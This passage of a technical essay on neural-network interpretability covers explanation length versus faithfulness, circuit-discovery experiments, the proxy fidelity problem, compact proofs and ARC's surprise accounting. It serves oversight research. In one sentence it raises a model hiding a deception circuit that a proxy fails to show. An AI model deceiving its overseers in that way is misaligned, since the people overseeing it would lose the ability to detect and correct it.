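Another way to narrow the task is to explain the network only near one input $x_0$, such as a loan application that it has rejected. Rao's Theorem 3.15 says that for an $L$-Lipschitz function and a ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$, an explanation with a worst-case error of $\delta$ inside the ball needs only

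$$O\left(\log\tfrac{Lr}{\delta}\right)$$

bits. If this were right, even a wide neighborhood would cost next to nothing.

The proof works when $r$ is at most $\delta/L$. The function then can't change by more than $\delta$ within the ball, so "it outputs $f(x_0)$" is a good enough explanation. The only cost is writing down that one value. (At $r=\delta/L$ the formula gives zero bits, so it leaves out even this.)

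For larger neighborhoods, Rao divides the ball into about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ smaller ones and describes a program that finds the small ball containing a given input and returns "the appropriate constant approximation" for it. The proof counts the bits for $r$, $\delta$ and $L$ but not for those constants. The program must either store all the constants, which takes exponentially many bits, or run the network to calculate them, which requires including the network in the program.

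Tent-shaped functions show that no better proof could save the theorem. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, the ball is a cube of side $2r$. Once $r$ is slightly more than $2\delta/L$, two tents taller than $\delta$ fit along each side, so $2^d$ fit in the cube. A single number was enough at about half this radius, but with 784 pixels some functions now need $2^{784}$ bits, or about $10^{236}$.

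Many functions are nearly straight over short distances. This justifies methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain one prediction at a time, better than the theorem Rao uses to justify them. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of straight-line distance, a linear formula is off by at most $Mr^2/2$ within a radius $r$. With $M=1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula stays within tolerance up to a radius of about 0.45, while a constant explanation of a function with $L=1$ does so only up to 0.1. For 784 pixels, the formula has 785 coefficients, which at 16 bits each take up as much space as half a page of text.

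So a person can read explanations of individual decisions, one at a time. But explaining the network on all its likely inputs this way requires enough neighborhoods to cover the data, and their number again grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

### When the inputs change

An explanation that is faithful on one distribution $D$ comes with a guarantee for another distribution $D'$ only if the two are similar enough. Suppose that no input is more than $R$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$. Then

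$$\mathcal E_{D'}(f,g)=\sum_x \frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\,D(x)\,d(f(x),g(x))\ \le\ R\,\mathcal E_D(f,g).$$

The network with two switches shows that the error can grow this much. The explanation "it always outputs 0" had an average error of 0.001, because both switches were on only one time in a thousand. If the new users turn both on half the time, that input is 500 times as likely as before, and the average error rises to 0.5.

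For long texts, $R$ can be huge even when the distribution changes only slightly. If every token of a 1,000-token prompt is just 1% more likely under the new distribution, the whole prompt is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely. An average error of 0.001 under the old distribution then gives a bound of 21 under the new one, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1.

If an input never occurs under $D$, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound for that input. When such inputs are rare, the average error still rises only slightly. If they make up 1% of the new inputs and the rest are distributed as before, the average error rises by at most 0.01, though the explanation can be wrong on every input in that 1%.

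Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of an image classifier's behavior lies away from the data. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. Then they compared the resulting images with natural images of the same class by counting the directions in which each set varies substantially.

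The natural images varied in about 10 dimensions, while the images that the network confidently assigned to the class varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. The nearest-neighbor method gave estimates of about 20 for the natural images and at least 500 for the confidently classified ones. For larger photographs, the confidently classified images varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. An explanation that is faithful on natural images can therefore leave out nearly all the images that the network would classify as cats. Hardly any of the omitted images would appear by chance, but anyone with access to the network can produce them in the same way.

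### What clean tests can show

In practice, nobody knows the average error exactly, and people estimate it by testing. Suppose we draw $n$ inputs at random from $D$, and the explanation correctly predicts the network's output on every one. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of such a clean result would be

$$(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}.$$

This is 5% or less when $p$ is at least $3/n$, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about $3/n$.

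A million clean tests thus allow a failure rate of three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Ruling out more than one failure per billion uses would take three billion clean tests. The bound also assumes that the uses come from the same distribution as the tests. If some inputs become $R$ times as likely, the bound weakens to $3R/n$.

The tests have to be new as well. If someone searches through many explanations and keeps one that fits the test data, it may fit by luck. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of $k$ bits or fewer. To be 95% sure that none with a failure rate above $p$ passes all $n$ tests, we need

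$$p\ \ge\ \frac{(k+1)\ln 2+3}{n}.$$

A shorter explanation needs less data to support it. For a book-length explanation of 4.8 million bits, showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 3.3 billion tests if the author used those tests to choose the explanation, but only 3,000 if the author finished it before testing.

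## Experiments on how explanation size and faithfulness trade off

Nobody can compute the curves $\varepsilon_f(k)$ and $\kappa_f(\delta)$ for a large network, but researchers have measured a similar trade-off for circuits. They count the components or connections in a circuit and check how well it reproduces the full network's outputs on a set of test prompts.

### Measuring a circuit

A language model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. To test a proposed circuit for this behavior, researchers run the circuit normally and ablate (overwrite) the outputs of all other components. They can replace each output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on a corrupted prompt, such as one with the two names swapped.

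The components are called nodes, and an edge carries one node's output to another. Circuit size is the number of nodes or edges.

One common measure of faithfulness starts from the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If $Y$ is the average of this difference over many prompts, then

$$F=\frac{Y(\text{circuit})-Y(\text{corrupted prompts})}{Y(\text{full model})-Y(\text{corrupted prompts})}.$$

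Suppose $Y$ is 4 for the full model and $-4$ when the names are swapped. A circuit with 95% faithfulness then has a $Y$ of 3.6, and one with 85% has a $Y$ of 2.8. Because $Y$, the difference in scores, is the logarithm of the odds, the full model makes "Mary" 55 times as likely as "John", and the two circuits make it 37 and 16 times as likely. All three would pick the right name. The measure is an average over prompts and uses only the scores of the two names.

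An edge count also measures only part of an explanation's length. Specifying 1,000 edges out of 32,491 takes about 6,400 bits, and specifying 16,000 takes about 32,500, which is a few pages of text. But those edges may connect entire blocks of the network. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, a single perceptron block has 4.7 million weights, which would fill four books at four bits per weight. A list of edges becomes a human-sized explanation only if someone can also briefly describe what each component does.

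### Raising the required faithfulness

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how the circuit for identifying indirect objects grows as the required faithfulness rises. Elimadi represented GPT-2 Small as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, connected by 32,491 edges.

Elimadi trained two copies of the model on the same billion tokens of additional text. One copy received standard training and the other received adversarial training, in which an attack tries to raise the model's loss by slightly shifting the numbers that represent each token, and the model learns to predict well despite the shifts. Both copies still chose the right name on more than 99% of test prompts.

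Elimadi then ranked the edges by their estimated importance and kept more and more of them, from the top down, until the circuit reached each level of faithfulness on 200 prompts:

| Faithfulness | Edges, standard training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The sizes tested roughly double at each step, so a result of 16,000 edges means the number needed is between 8,000 and 16,000. Going from 85% to 95% in the standard model therefore takes at least eight times as many edges and may require half the graph. The adversarially trained model needs at most about 6% of the graph.

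The difference also appeared in further tests. Four adversarially trained models passed Elimadi's checks for accuracy and robustness, and each needed at most 2,000 edges for 95% faithfulness. On a different web text dataset, the standard model needed 8,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000.

At 70%, though, the standard model had the smaller circuit. So which of two networks is easier to explain can depend on how much error one accepts. Elimadi also counted the internal features active on the task with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The adversarially trained model had 26% fewer active features, but its circuit at 85% faithfulness was no smaller.

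The circuits may be smaller because adversarial training discourages large changes in output after small changes in input, much as a lower Lipschitz constant would, but the experiment didn't test this. The training also made the model worse at a second task, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no preference for valid years.

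### Training networks to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks to be easy to analyze. Their models have the same general design as GPT-2 and learned from Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

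In each of the study's 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an optimization procedure searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The procedure froze all nodes outside the circuit at their average output over the training text. A node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight, so these circuits are much more detailed than Elimadi's.

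The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. These three sentences explain nearly everything the circuit does on the task.

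Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and that in a very long nested list the average would be too diluted to reach the threshold, so the model would close the list with only one bracket. The full model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also made the second. So a short explanation can correctly predict behavior on inputs unlike those used to find it.

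Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, forcing more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. Using larger models improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of what even these small models compute remain unexplained.

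Sparsity lets a reader understand some small parts of a network separately, but the whole network is still too long to read. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits. With ten million nonzero weights and four bits for each value, the full description takes about 154 million bits, or 32 books.

Even that has limits, because the same components are also used in other computations. The neurons and channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

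### Follow-ups on sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues' search scores circuits on how well they do the task, rather than on how closely they match the full model. A circuit might reach the right answers by a different method from the full model's, or avoid the full model's mistakes. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations.

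One circuit may not cover every wording of a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the important edges separately for each of 1,000 prompts, written from several sentence templates, in which GPT-2 Small had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The resulting circuits fell into two groups according to the template, and the groups shared almost no edges. In one case, an intervention based on one sentence's circuit and meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs in another sentence.

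Wu and colleagues tested the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had released, hoping that sparse training would lead a model to use the same circuit for all templates. The models still used different circuits for different templates. These circuits overlapped more in models with fewer nonzero weights, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, by a similar amount in one comparison. The greater overlap may therefore mean only that each component has more functions.

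A circuit found with one template may not indicate how long an explanation of the whole task would be. If ten templates use ten separate circuits, explaining them all takes about ten times as much text as explaining one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. An explanation never needs to be longer than the file of weights, but that limit is far too high to help a reader.

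One follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses an automated procedure based on language models to test whether each weight has an understandable role across the entire training distribution, rather than on chosen tasks. It concludes that the weights are interpretable. This addresses the problem of components with several functions, but a reader would still need to combine a very large number of weight descriptions to predict what the network does.

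### Simplified models on new kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, first released in 2023, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment to test whether an explanation that works on familiar inputs also works on new ones. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the closing brackets in sequences where every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

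The second layer does this by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that determine where it attends. One method kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most, and another replaced each vector with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. Both methods computed these directions or typical vectors from a sample of 1,000 training sequences. A third method didn't depend on data and made the layer attend to just one bracket at a time.

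The researchers compared each simplified model with the original on several test sets. One set reused the training data's patterns of opening and closing brackets but changed the bracket types. Others contained new patterns or deeper nesting.

On familiar patterns, four directions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original every time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. The density-ratio bound does not limit this disagreement, because the new patterns never occur in the first test set.

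The third method, attending to a single bracket, made the opposite error: it did slightly better than the original model on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time. It matched the original closely on everything else. A simplified explanation can therefore miss a model's mistakes as well as its abilities.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. The simplified versions were less faithful on functions in other programming languages. The gaps varied with the kind of prediction and seemed larger where the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets. Losing some detail mattered less where many nearby clues supported the same character.

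### Searching for the worst inputs

An explanation can also fail on the same kind of inputs that researchers used to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. One handles indirect objects, another handles the later-year task, and the third predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

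They measured the difference between the full model's probabilities $M$ and the circuit's probabilities $C$ with the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,C)$, which takes every possible next token into account and is zero if the two agree completely. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 3 nats means that the circuit gives that token a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

To ablate the rest of the model, they inserted its activity on a second prompt. In the original studies, the two prompts matched in most details, such as the place and the object in the sentences about names. The researchers also tried mixing prompts freely, since the published account of the names circuit doesn't involve places or objects. Each row below summarizes a million pairs of prompts:

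| Circuit | Second prompt | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Function parameters | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later years | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Indirect objects | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later years | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

With matched prompts, the largest divergence for the indirect-object circuit is 15 times the mean. A divergence that large would result if the circuit gave a probability of about one in 7,000 to a word that the full model predicts with near certainty. The prompts that cause such failures look ordinary. In one, Jacob and Stephen have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model correctly continues with "Stephen", but the circuit gives nearly all the probability to "Jacob". The circuit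 for later years does much better, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely answers are all valid years.

The figures for freely mixed prompts are harder to trust because they conflict with the outputs listed in the same paper. In one of the ten worst cases, with a divergence of 13.5, the model and the circuit both have "Allison" as their most likely next word. Since the model gives that name most of the probability, such a divergence would require the circuit to give it a probability of roughly one in a million. But the most likely of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens must have a probability of at least one in 50,257.

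With freely mixed prompts, the indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the object given was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The test sentences contained only eight objects, so other objects might reveal more failures.

Wu and colleagues have since shown that some alarming results for single prompts come from how researchers measure faithfulness. The formula for $F$ divides by the size of the full model's response. When the model scores the two answers almost equally, a small difference between circuit and model becomes a large relative error. In one example, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. The KL divergence doesn't divide by this quantity, so this problem doesn't explain the failure with the necklace.

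Random sampling can show how large the error is in the worst 1% of cases, but not in the single worst case. The largest divergence in the table is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and ruling out a larger error requires a proof.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Friedman and colleagues simplified parts of an existing network. Many researchers now train a separate, more readable network to stand in for the original, such as a sparse autoencoder or a cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder reproduces the outputs of a model's multilayer perceptron blocks using features that can affect several later layers. Researchers then look for circuits in the stand-in network and attribute them to the original model.

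*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, calls the difficulty with this approach the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a proxy may contain circuits that the original lacks, or lack circuits that the original has. Researchers could therefore find no circuit for deception in the proxy even though the original has one.

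*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates an unfaithful explanation of a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations. It matched the network's outputs but misrepresented how the network computed them.

A proxy's mechanism matters even to someone who only wants to predict outputs, because people check its agreement with the original on a limited set of inputs, and a different mechanism can produce different outputs on the rest. Suppose a model answers "In which country's capital is the Louvre?" by first finding the city and then the country, while its proxy has memorized a direct link from the museum to the country. Both answer correctly, but if the prompt adds that the museum has moved to Rome, only the two-step method can give the new answer.

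Barez and colleagues suggest testing proxies with interchange interventions. A researcher takes an internal value from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another, and checks whether the outputs of the proxy and the original change in the same way. In the museum example, a researcher could insert the value for a different city and see whether the country changes. Such tests can expose a wrong mechanism even when all ordinary outputs agree, but they too cover only the inputs and internal values that someone tries. Barez and colleagues also propose looking for a theorem that limits how far a proxy's computation can differ from the original's when the proxy reproduces the original's activity to a given accuracy.

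### Why a large circuit isn't a lower bound

None of these experiments shows that an explanation must be long. If a method finds a circuit of 16,000 edges, 16,000 edges are enough for the stated faithfulness, but a better method might find a much smaller circuit that is just as faithful. Elimadi's method scores edges one at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it can retain edges that are unnecessary given the others it keeps. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is intractable in general.

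Some published circuits contain unnecessary parts. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four circuits discovered in trained models and two built into networks by hand. They could remove about half the edges from the circuit for predicting later years, and about 20% from the one for identifying indirect objects, with little effect on faithfulness.

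In the same study, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, so they aren't arbitrary. None of the four discovered circuits matched the full model's performance closely enough to pass a strict test of equivalence, though the two built by hand did. The published circuits are therefore larger than they need to be for the faithfulness they achieve, but may still be too small to match the model exactly.

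The count also depends on the choice of nodes. Elimadi's edges connect whole attention heads and perceptron blocks, whereas each of Gao and colleagues' edges is one weight, so 1,000 of Elimadi's edges aren't comparable to nine of Gao and colleagues'. Arora, Wu and colleagues found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that ordinary perceptron neurons give circuits as small as features from sparse autoencoders do. Many researchers use those features as nodes because they expect individual neurons to give larger and less readable circuits.

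Even a proof that no smaller circuit exists would apply only to circuits, not to other kinds of explanation. A decision tree for the parity of 30 bits needs about a billion leaves, yet one line of text can explain the function. A large circuit could likewise follow a simple pattern that its edge count doesn't reflect.

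## Proving one property instead of explaining everything

Someone overseeing a network may need to know only one fact about its behavior, such as that a network controlling a machine never sends the motor more than its rated current. The lower bounds on explanation length don't apply to such facts, because a single proof can cover every function that shares some feature, whereas an explanation has to distinguish the network's function from nearly all others.

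Suppose a function of 40 switches looks up a number in a table $T$ of about a trillion random entries between $-1$ and 2, and then clamps it to the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(x)=\min(1,\ \max(0,\ T(x))).$$

No human-sized explanation can predict this function's outputs accurately, even on average. But "the output never exceeds 1" has a one-line proof, because the smaller of 1 and any other number is at most 1. The proof doesn't depend on the table, so it would also work for a larger one. Similarly, the last step of a language model turns scores into probabilities with a formula whose results are always positive and add up to 1, and we can prove this about a trillion-parameter model without looking at its weights.

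Other facts are just as short to state but much harder to prove, so for properties, the length that matters is the length of the proof. For example, if every entry in some other table happened to be below 0.9, "the output never exceeds 0.9" would also be true, but the only obvious proof would be to check all trillion entries.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how short such proofs can be for small transformers. They trained 151 models, from different random starting points, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no perceptron blocks and 8,320 weights. The property to prove was that a model answers correctly on at least a certain share of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

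Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem about models of this design: a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular model. People can read the theorem, but the record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. They devised 102 such calculations. At one extreme is brute force, which runs the model on every input, and at the other is the trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0%. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

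| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Quadratic | 2 million | 28.3% |
| Trivial | 0 | 0% |

The estimate for brute force looks too high. Running a model of this size on four numbers takes about 66,000 operations, so running it on all the inputs takes about 1.1 trillion. Even by this lower estimate, the cubic proof is more than 30,000 times shorter and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

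The names describe how proof length grows with the range of numbers. Doubling the range makes the brute-force proof 32 times as long, the cubic proof eight times and the quadratic proof about four times. The last three nontrivial proofs therefore differ more in length for larger models than they do in the table.

### How understanding shortens a proof

The models find the largest number by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is smaller by one. With the input 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 therefore gets $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or about 53%, of the attention, and the model outputs 50.

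The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input 20, 3, 50, 31, and compare the model's score for 50 with its score for some wrong answer. Apart from a positive factor, the lead of the right answer is a sum,

$$F+c(20)+c(3),$$

where $F$ comes from the largest number and the final one, which has a special role because the model answers from that position. This sum is the average of $F+2c(20)$ and $F+2c(3)$, which are the leads for the inputs 20, 20, 50, 31 and 3, 3, 50, 31. If the right answer is ahead on both of those inputs, it must also be ahead on the original.

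The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. There are only about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a final and a third number, each with a few possible arrangements. A number's position also has a small effect, which the proof covers by assuming the least favorable order. This assumption is one reason the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

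The shorter proofs use more detailed knowledge. The attention a number receives rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on the final number. Numbers well below the largest therefore get very little attention, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst member each time.

Taking the worst case separately for each part of a network can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd and nothing when it is even, while another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but the two minimums add up to zero. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on the largest number can move that dependence into the first part before taking the minimum, which recovers the full 10. The sub-cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 70.2% with this trick and 34.9% without it.

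Gross and colleagues also found that a more accurate understanding of a model gives a better guarantee at the same proof length. Some of their proofs treat the table of attention scores as if it came entirely from one pattern, the size of the number attended to. Models for which this was closer to true tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy.

The proofs are compact only by comparison with brute force. Two million operations would take a person more than three weeks at one per second, and the model has only 8,320 weights. A person gets a theorem short enough to read and a number that a computer can check. Gross and colleagues had little success shortening the part of the proof about copying, and they report that the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights into the models.

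A follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), used compact proofs to test explanations of networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. Earlier work that claimed to explain these networks left much of their internal structure unexplained. A more complete explanation led to useful accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation. A failed proof can therefore reveal that an explanation is wrong, which is hard to discover by testing a circuit on sample prompts.

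### Small errors without a pattern

The models' attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the result, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so it seems safe to ignore the rest. But multiplying the matrices in full makes the proof longer. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately and then show that the parts left out don't matter.

The leftovers are small and look like random noise. They typically mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the same direction. The sum of 32 terms of size 1 with random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, but in the worst case it is 32. With matrices 32 wide and three multiplications in a row, the worst case is 181 times the typical size. At a width of 4,096, it would be 262,144 times.

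For this reason, when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. Multiplying the matrices shows that they don't, but the proof was supposed to avoid that long calculation. In a network with many layers, even this calculation is impossible, because the nonlinear steps between the layers depend on the input.

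### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that provable guarantees will ever work for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that the standard of proof is too strict because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

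ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For pi, treating the digits as random gives an estimate of one tenth. This estimate, unlike a proof, may have to change if someone finds a pattern in the digits. For the largest-number models, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) uses ideas similar to those in the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

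Without a requirement of proof, researchers need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes to count how much of the behavior remains surprising:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the choices and coincidences that the explanation has to specify. The second is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the explanation assigns to the behavior. A long explanation can therefore be as bad as an empty one, even if it predicts everything.

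ARC's example is a circuit that takes eight on-off inputs. It has two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, but the output is always TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the $2^8=256$ outputs is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND costs one bit, and it lowers the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)$, or 106.25 bits. Further patterns lower the total again:

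| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total, since it takes 15 bits to describe and removes only about 15 bits of surprise. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it explains everything. By De Morgan's law, "not both $a$ and $b$" means the same as "not $a$, or not $b$". One half of the circuit therefore always gives the opposite of the other half, so at least one of them is TRUE.

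The final explanation also proves that the output is always TRUE, and it stays short for larger circuits of this kind. With 64 switches, brute force would check $2^{64}$ cases, while the same explanation would take 191 bits. The intermediate explanations prove nothing, but they still make the behavior less surprising.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Surprise accounting also gives ARC a test for full understanding. A network is fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks takes ten bits of optimization. A larger total means that something about the network is still unexplained. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on the optimization.

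In January 2026, ARC released a collection of small networks that it had been trying to understand in this sense. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

ARC spent longest studying networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these networks reads only two numbers, so it has to report the position of the smaller one. It has ten parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

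If the two numbers are $x_0$ and $x_1$, the difference between the network's two scores is

$$a_0x_0-a_1x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in each of six regions. In four of these regions, the network is always right as long as the correct one of the two coefficients is larger. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they do agree to about one part in 2,000.

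Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters accounts for 14 bits of surprise. Comparing the coefficients in the first four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about that much optimization to find such a network. The small mismatch between the nearly equal coefficients also correctly predicts the error rate, with no need to run the network on any examples.

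Going through the regions one by one doesn't work for larger networks of this type, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, but it is less sure that this explanation is complete.

The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, while others do the same but leave out a recent number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade network or derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights.

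At 32 bits per weight, the network's file is less than two kilobytes, so its length can't be the difficulty. Computing one answer takes about 2,900 multiplications, which a patient person could do by hand in several working days. By the definitions used so far, the weights are a human-sized explanation that is faithful everywhere and that someone can use. Yet nobody can say why the network is right 95.3% of the time, except by trying it on many inputs.

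Readers have since tried to explain this network. One found a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far, that closely matches the activity of four neurons. Another divided the inputs into cases within which the network behaves linearly. These analyses describe more of the network's behavior but don't yet derive its accuracy from the weights. When ARC later announced a contest for estimation methods, it still described trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models".

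### Estimating rare failures from the weights

ARC no longer requires that people be able to understand the explanation. Under the approach in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program uses it to estimate how often the network behaves in a certain way, and the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random tests that use the same amount of computation.

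This could help with rare failures. As we saw, a million clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of three in a million. But suppose that a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get a $10^{-18}$ probability of catastrophe. A few million tests are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ tests.

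The first results are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output without running it on any input. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how the averages, variances and more complicated statistics change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times too small for random testing to detect, with an error below 30%.

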